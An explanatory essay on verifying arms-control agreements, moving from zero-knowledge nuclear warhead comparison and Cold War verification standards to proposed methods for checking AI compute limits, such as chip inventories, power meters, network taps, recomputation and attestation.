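The inspectors learn nothing about the design, because any pair of matching warheads would give totals of 5,000. If someone has removed plutonium from the second warhead, more neutrons pass through it, say 1,500, and its detector shows 5,300. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is about √5,000 ≈ 71, so an excess of 300 is unlikely to be chance.

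A cheater could try to hide it by preloading one detector with 3,500 instead of 3,800, but would not know which warhead that detector would end up behind:

| Preloaded counts | Total behind the genuine warhead | Total behind the altered warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| 3,500 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

The trick works only if the inspectors happen to put the 3,500 detector behind the altered warhead, and there is a one-in-two chance that they will. The chance that it works five times in a row is (½)⁵, or about 3%, so Glaser (2015) gives 95% confidence after five rounds.

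A real system would use many detectors, which together would form an image if the preloaded counts did not cancel it out. In simulations of an earlier version, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified warhead core.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) then demonstrated the idea on test objects. The detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them. The bubbles store the count without electronics, so nobody has to search a circuit for hidden functions.

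Other physicists have used a different property: each isotope strongly absorbs neutrons of particular energies. The inspected side places a secret layer of material, called an encrypting filter, in the neutron beam, so inspectors measure only the warhead and filter together. They repeat the measurement with the same filter and the reference warhead, and the results should match. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment showing that the method is feasible. Inspectors can still infer an upper limit on the material in the warhead, but a filter with 1 or 2 kilograms of plutonium makes that limit too high to be useful.

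*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) goes further by removing digital hardware from the entire measurement chain. It also cites a recent study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combined zero-knowledge verification with deep learning, so Chinese scientists are working on the problem too.

### Is the reference warhead genuine?

All these comparisons depend on a genuine reference warhead. If the inspected side supplies two identical fakes, both detectors in the example show 5,000 and the inspectors approve them. Britain and Norway ran into this difficulty too and called it the initialization problem. Their inspectors asked for documents about the bomb's history, but such documents are of little use unless measurements support them.

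AWE, the British nuclear weapons laboratory, judged that radiation measurements alone were unlikely to authenticate warheads robustly under a global treaty, because the results become less accurate as warhead designs become more complex.

A partial solution is for inspectors to choose the reference warhead at random from missiles ready for launch. It is unlikely to be a fake, because a government that armed those missiles with fakes would weaken its own forces. Inspectors may not be able to get more assurance than that. They would then have to keep the warhead under seal for as long as they used it, and they would need a separate one for each type.

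### Building an instrument both sides can accept

If both sides design the instrument together, each knows what every part is for and can reject a part it doesn't understand. MacArthur and colleagues would allow no sealed "black boxes" from either side. But designing the instrument together does not prove that the finished one matches the design.

Choosing at random between identical copies helps with this. The inspected side certifies several copies, and the inspectors pick one to use and another to take home and dismantle. The dismantled copy never returns, so it can't leak anything. Suppose there are ten copies and the inspected side has rigged five. It succeeds only if the copy in use is rigged and the copy taken home is clean, which has a chance of

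5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%

If the inspectors take five copies home, a cheater does best by rigging just one, and the chance of success falls to 10%. These figures hold only if the inspectors' laboratory would notice the alteration and nobody swaps the copies later. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the process can be cumbersome and expensive because both sides must keep track of every copy.

Simple electronics leave fewer places to hide an alteration. The Trilateral designers removed every software function they could and put the rest on chips that nobody could rewrite. Old electronics also help, because nobody making a chip in the 1970s could have planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection. Glaser and another physicist, Moritz Kütt, built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran early Apple computers and has only a few thousand transistors. Inspectors would still have to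 confirm the chip's age.

Each side can also bring its own instrument, as in the Black Sea and in the 1988 yield measurements. This largely removes the need for authentication but makes certification harder, so it suits measurements that reveal few secrets.

The same problem is much harder with AI chips, because a modern one has billions of transistors. Baker considered verifying AI agreements through mechanisms built into the chips, with inspections to confirm that nobody had tampered with them. But sabotage can be almost invisible. Engineers have shown that changing the trace impurities in parts of a chip can compromise it without adding any circuitry. Some researchers think rival governments will never trust the same chip, and propose that each side use its own computers inside the data center. A passive optical splitter, which has no electronics, would give both sides the same copy of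 the data entering and leaving the building. The inspected side would check everything the inspecting side's computers sent out, so that those computers could report a result without leaking secrets. The proposal is at an early stage, but it would let each government rely on hardware it had chosen itself.

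## How much uncertainty is acceptable, and who decides?

An instrument that both sides trust can still be wrong, so each government has to decide how much error it will accept. In the 1970s, American officials called verification "adequate" if the United States could catch any militarily significant cheating in time to respond. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification instead and presented it as a stricter test.

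### From "adequate" to "effective"

The standard of adequate verification probably comes from President Nixon's July 1969 letter to Gerard Smith, his chief negotiator in the SALT talks. Nixon did not promise certainty in the letter. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a capability nobody could attain. They expressed adequacy in five levels of confidence, from high to very low.

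Reagan's officials thought earlier governments had set too low a standard for verification. "Unverifiable agreements only increase uncertainty, tensions, and risks," Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in July 1981, in a statement quoted by Shearer, an Air Force colonel. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes the administration's standard as more stringent and says it emphasized on-site inspection. Reagan also demanded "strict compliance with all provisions" of arms agreements, and repeated the demand in *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

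The official definition of "effective" was milder. At hearings on the INF Treaty, the negotiator Paul Nitze said it meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit, which is nearly the same as the earlier "adequate" standard. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker tightened the definition by adding that the United States should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, records both statements, and New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* calls the combination the closest thing to an official test.

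Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,500 missiles with one warhead each, and one country secretly keeps ten more. Inspectors have a 10% chance each year of finding any particular hidden missile, independently of the others. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Hidden missiles | Chance of finding at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% |
| 100 | 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or over 99.9% |

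Ten hidden missiles would add less than 1% to the force. Under the adequate standard, a government could accept a 35% chance of missing them, because its inspectors would almost certainly notice a hundred. Nitze's definition leads to the same conclusion. James Baker's addition requires the inspectors to notice if the country hides ten more every year, well before the total reaches a hundred. A government that took "strict compliance" literally might want a 90% chance of finding even one missile. Its inspectors would have to be nine times as likely to find each one, which would require far more access.

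The standards also differ on how to respond once inspectors find the ten missiles. Under the adequate standard, the missiles hardly matter. A critic of SALT replied in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* that a breach matters mainly for what it reveals about the adversary's attitudes, and ten deliberately hidden missiles would reveal a good deal.

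Both views had some support after the INF Treaty. An official American report listed six Soviet violations, such as leaving two missiles at a base after they should have been removed. Hafemeister, who had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judged none of them militarily significant and attributed most to sloppiness. A seventh case was more troubling. In early 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 SS-23s, a type the Soviet Union had promised to eliminate, and it found out only because East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. The US government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, but it did not delay START over missiles equal to about 4% of the 1,846 the Soviets had destroyed.

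### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, thought governments worried too much about detection and too little about what would follow it. He made the case in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and in a 1961 article that Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes at length. The argument goes like this:

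1. A government tempted to cheat compares the likely gain with the consequences of getting caught.
2. Detection has no consequences unless the injured side reacts.
3. The injured side may do very little. World opinion has a short memory, and the government may have other policies it does not want to endanger.
4. A reaction that only restores the old military balance is a weak threat, because the cheater ends up no worse off than before. Iklé's summary of the cheater's view was "heads you lose, tails we're even".
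5. The injured side must therefore be ready to go further, even at the cost of higher military spending and a renewed arms race.

Some simple arithmetic supports the fourth step. Say that successful cheating is worth 10 units to a government and the chance of detection is 90%. If the other side merely restores the balance, the cheater's average gain is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so cheating still pays. Raising detection to 99% cuts the gain to 0.1 but does not remove it. With detection still at 90%, a penalty of P changes the average to

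0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × P

which is negative once P exceeds about 1.1. A small but reliable penalty would do more than a large improvement in the sensors.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is a difficult case for Iklé. A 1987 column in Crisis Magazine, *Slings and Arrows*, complained that everyone agreed the radar was a violation and Reagan had done nothing commensurate about it. Two years later Moscow admitted the breach, largely because it wanted START. Nobody had planned to withhold START as a penalty when the ABM Treaty was signed. Fixing penalties in advance can also do harm when the evidence is doubtful, since it commits a government to punishing violations that may not have happened.

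Roberts points out that by 2001 governments also had more ways to respond to violations than Iklé had foreseen, including standing commissions and the UN Security Council. But a government that wants its allies to help punish a violator has to convince them, and many had stopped trusting American evidence after Washington failed to substantiate its "yellow rain" charges of Soviet-backed chemical warfare in Asia. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, repeats the old complaint that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process.

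### Technical limits and political choices

Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) follows the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She argues that some claims about a treaty are wrong on technical grounds, because instruments have detection limits and measurable false-alarm rates, and methods of evasion have costs. But measurements can't determine how much of the remaining risk a government should tolerate. Legislators, military leaders and officials decide that, and they have different interests and ideas. The verification they accept as adequate is therefore a compromise, both within each government and between governments, and it can change even when the instruments don't.

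American presidents applied different standards to different weapons. During SALT, Nixon told Smith to "raise the flag of on-site inspection" if Moscow proposed banning multiple-warhead missiles. Allan Krass recounts in SIPRI's *Verification* that Smith believed Nixon must have known the Soviets would probably refuse. In 1987 six US agencies split three to three over whether the Soviets had probably exceeded the 150 kt testing limit, and Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on testing, thought the process had been politicized. The standard could also loosen. In 2007 a senior American official, Paula DeSutter, said that START's detailed lists and verification measures were "no longer necessary", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

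Two political scientists, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, think Gallagher has the causes in the wrong order. In their view, domestic politics is an obstacle only because inspections expose secrets. If inspections were harmless, a president could win over the hawks by offering as many as they wanted. This argument is persuasive about hawks who fear cheating, but not about people who want to keep the weapon. According to an analysis Krass cites, many of the Reagan officials who publicly called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable opposed any such ban, so more inspectors would not have changed their minds.

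### When proof of compliance exposes weakness

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, begin with a puzzle. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer a treaty that leaves them equally secure for less money. Cheating alone can't explain why they seldom sign one, because with enough access each could see that the other was complying. The explanation has three parts:

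1. Monitoring must be good enough to make secret arming a bad bet.
2. If satellites and spies are not good enough, inspectors have to go in, and they may see things that would help their government win a war or an arms race. Above some level of access, that government would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the treaty.
3. A treaty is possible only if the access needed for the first purpose is below the level that becomes dangerous. Often it isn't.

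Their model puts a number on the first requirement. Leaving out its discount for future gains, a government will not cheat if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the treaty, which the cheater loses if it is caught or its new weapons become known. G is the gain from having the weapons, and k is the cost of the attempt. If λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the right side is 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so τ must be at least 62.5%. If G is only 30, τ can be as low as 37.5%.

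Now suppose that any access giving more than a 50% chance of detection would reveal too much. A detection chance between 37.5% and 50% would work for the less valuable weapon, but no level would work for the more valuable one, even though both governments would prefer a treaty to an arms race.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a ship that takes years to build is hard to hide. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have shown France how few weapons Britain had. Its navy minister called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard".

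Iraq is a starker example. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

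The difficulty with this theory is that the danger of inspection is partly a matter of opinion. Coe and Vaynman explain the INF Treaty by saying that between 1983 and 1987 both sides came to see the risk as mild. The Americans had designed a less revealing inspection, which supports the theory. But Soviet factories held much the same secrets as before. The Soviet leadership had decided that its generals were mostly protecting their own incompetence, which sounds more like Gallagher's explanation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) adds that governments also negotiate to gain an advantage, so some talks may fail because one side sees no advantage in a deal, however safe the inspections are.

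### Telling a weapon from a civilian machine

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why some technologies are so much harder to limit than others. Nearly all have civilian uses, so that alone can't be the reason. They point to two properties. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see while they look. They sorted 24 technologies accordingly:

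| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and recent satellites: a "dead zone" |

Some technologies moved from one category to another, and the prospects for a treaty changed as a result. In the 1960s few satellites did more than one job, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without any inspections. By the late 1970s satellites had both military and commercial uses, and a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons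 failed. The Biological Weapons Convention, the only treaty in the dead zone, has no standing verification system.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI belongs in the dead zone too. Military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, and no government will want to let a rival see code that it uses everywhere. This is a good argument against a treaty limiting *military* AI, but a weaker one against a limit on large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know what a model is for if the rule applied to every run above a certain size. Their study deliberately leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it offers no direct evidence about AI chips. The second property remains a problem, since one data center may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day. Baker, whose comparison with nuclear treaties is more hopeful, still expects governments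 to resist costly verification as long as AI security is a low priority.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argued in August 2026 that for AI these problems make one another worse. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and every such run would have to be monitored. The agreement would give each side warning, so that neither had to prepare for a surprise, but it would not cap what either could build.

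Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run technical office would compare these with inventories of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong. The trouble would start with what the records reveal:

1. To check a run, the office may want to know how many chips a data center has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts show how fast a country could mobilize its computing power and which buildings do secret work. Fearing this, the inspected side restricts the data.
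2. With less data, the inspecting side is less sure that the other is complying.
3. People at home whose consent the agreement needs point to the doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which increases the original fear of spying.

Better AI helps analysts find an undeclared run, but it also helps them extract secrets from harmless-looking records, perhaps years after receiving them. The inspected side has to allow for software that doesn't exist yet, so better monitoring can make agreement harder.

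Some of the doubt in the third step already exists. A July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy asserts that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules. Sensor data could address part of that charge. But Krass observed that where people presume guilt, an ambiguous event leaves suspicion even after someone has explained it, and no amount of evidence can prove total compliance.

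Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the other collected, kept and passed on. He also wants independent teams to test claims about evasion under assumptions agreed beforehand and to publish their margins of error, so that an opponent can't raise a new hypothetical loophole each time agreement is near. Joint technical trials should begin before governments harden their positions, and should run in much shorter cycles than the Group of Scientific Experts, which took two decades. Like Iklé, he would settle the penalties in advance, starting with extra inspections and possibly extending to suspended access to markets. Detection would also have to come during the training run, since a warning is of little use after someone has copied the finished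 model.

He expects these measures to slow the loop without stopping it. Nobody has shown that filtering would work against a determined state, and the agreement could not limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. The case also assumes that both governments want warning. If a lead in AI proved lasting and decisive, the leader would have no reason to reveal its progress.

### Does the loop have to run away?

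Daley shows that each step pushes toward the next, but not how strongly. Suppose the inspecting side asks for ten extra visits, is refused, and asks for more because the refusal leaves it in doubt. The total requested approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20 visits if each new demand is half the size of the last, but grows without limit if each is 1.2 times the last.

Iraq looks like the second case. The United States kept asking for more access, and each refusal made it more suspicious. But only Iraq was under inspection, so the United States could demand more without exposing its own secrets. In the INF talks the inspections would be mutual, so the Americans dropped their demand to inspect anywhere. William Colby, a former CIA director, once doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like to see "Soviet colonels" walking through its secret workshops. The two sides signed a treaty that allowed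 less access. A loop can also end in a smaller treaty, as when the 1963 test ban left out underground tests and SALT concentrated on launchers that satellites could count.

Uppsala University (2026) concludes, more pessimistically, that verified treaties need mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability, and that this moment has passed. Both sides were certainly vulnerable, but there is less evidence of trust. In a 1980 poll that Krass cites, 90% of Americans favored continuing arms talks, and about half of them thought the Soviets would probably not comply with an agreement. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) explains the timing differently. Political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can persuade a government that expects deception to take a calculated risk on a treaty with intensive verification. Gorbachev's rise to power fits that description.

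Daley's agreement would apply to both countries, so American companies and agencies would have to meet every demand Washington made of Beijing. That should restrain anyone who wants the agreement, but it won't restrain people who hope the talks fail, because an impossible standard would help them get what they want. Relying on satellites, the other Cold War way around the problem, is still attractive for nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes replacing on-site visits with remote sensing and agreed measures to make weapons visible. Satellites would help less with AI because they can't tell a declared training run from an undeclared one.

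## What evidence could show how AI chips were used?

To show that it was keeping a limit on large training runs, a country would have to prove that it used its declared data centers as stated and that it had no large undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, identifies four ways to cheat. A country can report its work falsely, report forbidden work truthfully and hope nobody notices, do extra work in a declared data center, or do it in a hidden one.

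A cheater needs to evade only the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 99% of false reports but only 20% of hidden data centers, a sensible cheater would build a hidden data center, and the chance of detection would be about 20%.

### Looking for undeclared data centers

The most useful evidence is probably the chipmakers' sales records. A cheating country can leave chips off its own inventory, and inspectors who sample only from that inventory will never pick a missing one. They could instead choose serial numbers from the sales records and ask to see those chips. Suppose a country has bought two million chips and diverted 20,000, or 1%. If inspectors ask for 300 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

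1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A missing chip might have broken, so Baker and colleagues would track samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace, and by one estimate NVIDIA shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024 alone. The sample would also miss smuggled chips and chips from a factory that falsifies its records. Consumer graphics chips are another gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an AI agreement, leaves them out of its analysis, although the best of them are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips.

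Satellites can detect construction, cooling equipment and heat. If each chip and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts (an assumed figure), 100,000 chips draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to disguise. The 20,000 diverted chips would draw 28 megawatts, and their owner could spread them over several buildings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined state could get around them. Inspectors could visit suspicious sites. They could also check declared data centers for hidden rooms during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities.

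*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rated the IAEA's methods by how easily they would transfer to AI. A public database of news, shipping records and company announcements scored high because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Compulsory hardware inventories scored low because no international body has the power to demand them. A treaty could create such a body, so the low score mostly reflects the current lack of one.

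The people who work on an AI project are another source of evidence. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's report on Gemini names 1,254. If 300 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 30 people, it is 26%. But a government would choose loyal people and watch them, so their decisions would not be independent. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees meet inspectors regularly in private, so that a meeting doesn't mark anyone as an informer. They also warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

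### How long does a large training run take?

For declared data centers, the basic calculation is simple. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula a cloud company could use to add up a customer's computing:

compute = peak speed of each chip × utilization × time × number of chips

Utilization is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly that of an H100. At 40% utilization they perform

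100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

so a training run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. The 20,000 diverted chips would need about 145 days.

Inspectors may be able to count the chips and time the run, but utilization is much harder to establish. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. About 50% is common for training.

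| Utilization | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Operations after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 39 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 29 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 23 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 19 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

If the limit were 10^26, a 30-day run on these chips would be legal at 30% utilization and illegal at 40%.

The same uncertainty could hide extra work. Suppose a country declares a run of 10^26 operations and inspectors assume 40% utilization, so they expect it to take 29 days. If the engineers achieve 50%, the run takes 23 days. In the 5.8 days left over, the chips could secretly perform another 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the declared run. Inspectors could assume 50% instead, but then an honest operator that achieved only 40% would have 5.8 days of chip time it couldn't explain. A customer could also split its work among several cloud companies, so the companies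 would have to pool their records.

### What can a power meter add?

Busy chips use more electricity than idle ones, so a power meter might narrow the estimate of how much computing they did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on NVIDIA's A100 chips, assuming the operator was trying to fool the meter. In the worst case, the readings could not exclude hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so they set no useful limit. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times the capacity. Under the strictest extra conditions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work, the upper limit on hidden computation fell to 0.059 times the capacity.

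If those fractions held for the 100,000 chips above, which can perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 29 days at full capacity, the operator could hide a second run of about 10^26 operations from inspectors who relied on the meter alone. Under the strictest conditions, it could hide at most about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Most of that reduction comes from what inspectors can do besides reading the meter.

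Power readings reveal little about a company's methods. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, suggests that this could make the readings more acceptable to rival governments.

### From a recording to a verdict

Inspectors need better evidence to learn what the chips were computing. Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes recording a data center's network traffic and rerunning random samples of the work. It develops the idea of letting each government rely on its own computers instead of a shared chip.

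The design depends on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the data, and in practice nobody can find different data that fit it. A country that hands over a hash today has committed itself to the data without showing them. The system works like this:

1. A device called a network tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers over its outside link, including users' requests and the model's answers.
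2. The tap calculates a hash for each batch of traffic and sends out only the hashes. Both sides receive the same copy. The inspected side recalculates the hashes to make sure the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The inspected side keeps the traffic and labels each stretch of it, for example as an answer to a request or a file download.
4. The inspecting side later picks some hashes at random and asks for the matching traffic.
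5. The inspected side feeds that traffic into a sealed room inside its own data center. The room holds at least three computer systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each system checks that the traffic matches the hashes.
6. Each system reruns the recorded work using the declared model and settings, and compares the output with the recording. It also checks the work against the treaty, for example by looking up the model on a list of approved ones.
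7. If the systems agree, a short verdict leaves the room and both sides see it.

Suppose a country runs an unapproved model and labels its answers as the work of an approved one. It can't alter the recorded traffic afterward, because the altered version wouldn't match the hash. If it supplies the real traffic, the systems rerun the requests on the approved model and get different answers.

Missing traffic, or traffic that doesn't match its hash, counts as a failed check. A rerun that gives a different answer is less clear, because either a false declaration or a technical fault could be the cause. If the three systems disagree, no verdict is released and the two sides have to investigate.

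### How many records would inspectors have to check?

By Cankaya's figures, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects 0.1% of the records. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so a larger data center wouldn't need many more checks. Computers could make thousands of these checks a day, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year.

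Even so, 0.1% comes to 17 million requests a day in Cankaya's example, where a company with 200,000 chips answers 17 billion. Sampling is good at catching a violation that leaves traces in many records, as a large secret training run probably would, but poor at catching a handful of dangerous requests.

The 95% also assumes that checking a record of a violation always detects it. If it does so only half the time, the chance falls to 78%. If one honest record in 1,000 failed to reproduce, 3,000 daily checks would also raise three false alarms a day. Cankaya proposes measuring the normal rate of faults before the system goes into use, and having both sides agree on how to investigate them. Otherwise a cheater could blame a malfunction, or the inspecting side could treat every malfunction as a violation.

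### What the design reveals, hides and assumes

The inspecting side receives hashes and verdicts, but not customers' requests, training data or a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The hashes don't reveal what kind of data they cover, though the number of hashes probably gives a rough idea of how busy the network is. A rigged system in the sealed room could also leak one bit of information each time it deliberately disagreed with the others, so the two sides would need to limit how many disagreements they tolerated.

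The main assumption is that the servers can communicate only through the tapped link. Someone would have to guard the building, inspect the cables, and block or drown out signals that might escape by radio or along power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden communication below about a thousand bits a second, but not to eliminate it. The sealed room needs stricter protection because even a few leaked bits could matter there.

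The design also assumes that the systems can reproduce the original output exactly. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The operator would therefore have to record the hardware, the software, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together.

Training is harder to check than answering requests. During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data, and a tap on the outside link captures none of it. Inspectors would have to seal off the whole training cluster as one unit or tap much faster internal connections. This is a serious weakness for an agreement that limits training runs, because the best-developed part of the design is for checking how chips answer requests.

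*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a version of the tap in more detail, but this design is also schematic. It would supply raw evidence for later checks, and other tools would be needed to assess compliance. Neither design would find an undeclared data center.

### Could the chip or a mathematical proof do the job instead?

Attestation would remove the need for much of this equipment by having the chip sign a statement about its own work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's H100 does this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, the chip checks its basic software when it starts, and a separate processor verifies the signed report. According to the paper, the method still needs research before governments could rely on it to check AI workloads.

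Attestation gives the most direct view of a chip's work, but the inspecting side has to trust the company that designed the chip. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of technology. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestation from trusted hardware is probably not enough on its own when a hostile state controls the data center. Current versions of attestation also don't handle the largest models well.

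In *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose putting a separate processor next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that reveals tampering, and publishing its design. Engineers could add such devices to existing chips. Building them into new chips would be more secure but much slower. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in advanced AI development.

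A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. No foreign computer would have to handle secret data, so the sealed room would be unnecessary. But the proofs are slow to produce. In an experiment Cankaya cites, a single A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a fairly small model. At that speed, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 chips about 11,000. If 11,000 random checks found nothing wrong, inspectors could be 95% confident that violations affected less than 0.028% of requests. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance, though the estimate extrapolates from much smaller models.

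The proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't exactly reproduce the rounding on AI chips. Most versions also require the operator to publish the model's structure. A proof that one computation ran doesn't show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still need taps or some other way to account for the chips' remaining time.

| | Recomputation in a sealed room | Attestation on the chip | Zero-knowledge proofs |
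|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspecting side must trust | Its own computers, the taps and the guards | The chip's designer and manufacturer | The mathematics and the record of traffic |
| Where secret data go | Into the sealed room | Nowhere outside the protected hardware | Nowhere outside the operator's computers |
| Main obstacle | Keeping the servers and the room isolated | Weak security and slow replacement of chips | The cost of each proof |

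### How close are these methods to working?

Baker and colleagues group the possible evidence into six "layers", each of which could in principle check a whole agreement. They describe how ready each layer is but don't estimate dates.

| Layer | Evidence | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the chips' work | Some exist, but attackers could probably get around them |
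| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The analysis is unsolved, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, combined with recomputation | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' accounts | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
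| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use already; other countries can't easily check the findings |

The paper calls the layers "largely independent", which is a slight overstatement. Whistleblower programs, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on people revealing what they know, so a government that can keep a small, loyal group quiet may defeat all three at once.

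*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the same year, is more specific about timing. It concludes that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. New features inside chips would take several years to deploy, while separate devices such as network taps might take as little as several months of focused work. The study acknowledges unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of using these devices on a large scale. It also proposes running the checks in a neutral data center that both sides build and guard, whereas Cankaya keeps them inside the inspected side's own facility so that secret data never leave.

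Two companies were running pilots in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post published after 28 July, describes both. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The system uses a method called DiFR, which can compare a rerun with the original even when small rounding differences keep them from matching exactly. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded "red team", whose job is to attack the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

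The post gives no results from either pilot, such as how often the systems detected cheating or raised false alarms. Both companies build the technology they describe and so have an interest in its success. Lucid's arrangement reduces that problem by giving the attackers control of the tests. Even good results would come from a much smaller system than the data center in the earlier calculation, which has 100,000 chips, while a rack holds at most a few dozen of them.

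### Which claims have faced a determined attacker?

Chip security has been tested the hardest, and outside researchers have repeatedly broken protections from major companies, sometimes on small budgets. Kimpson and colleagues tested power readings against a cheating operator and found them weak without extra checks.

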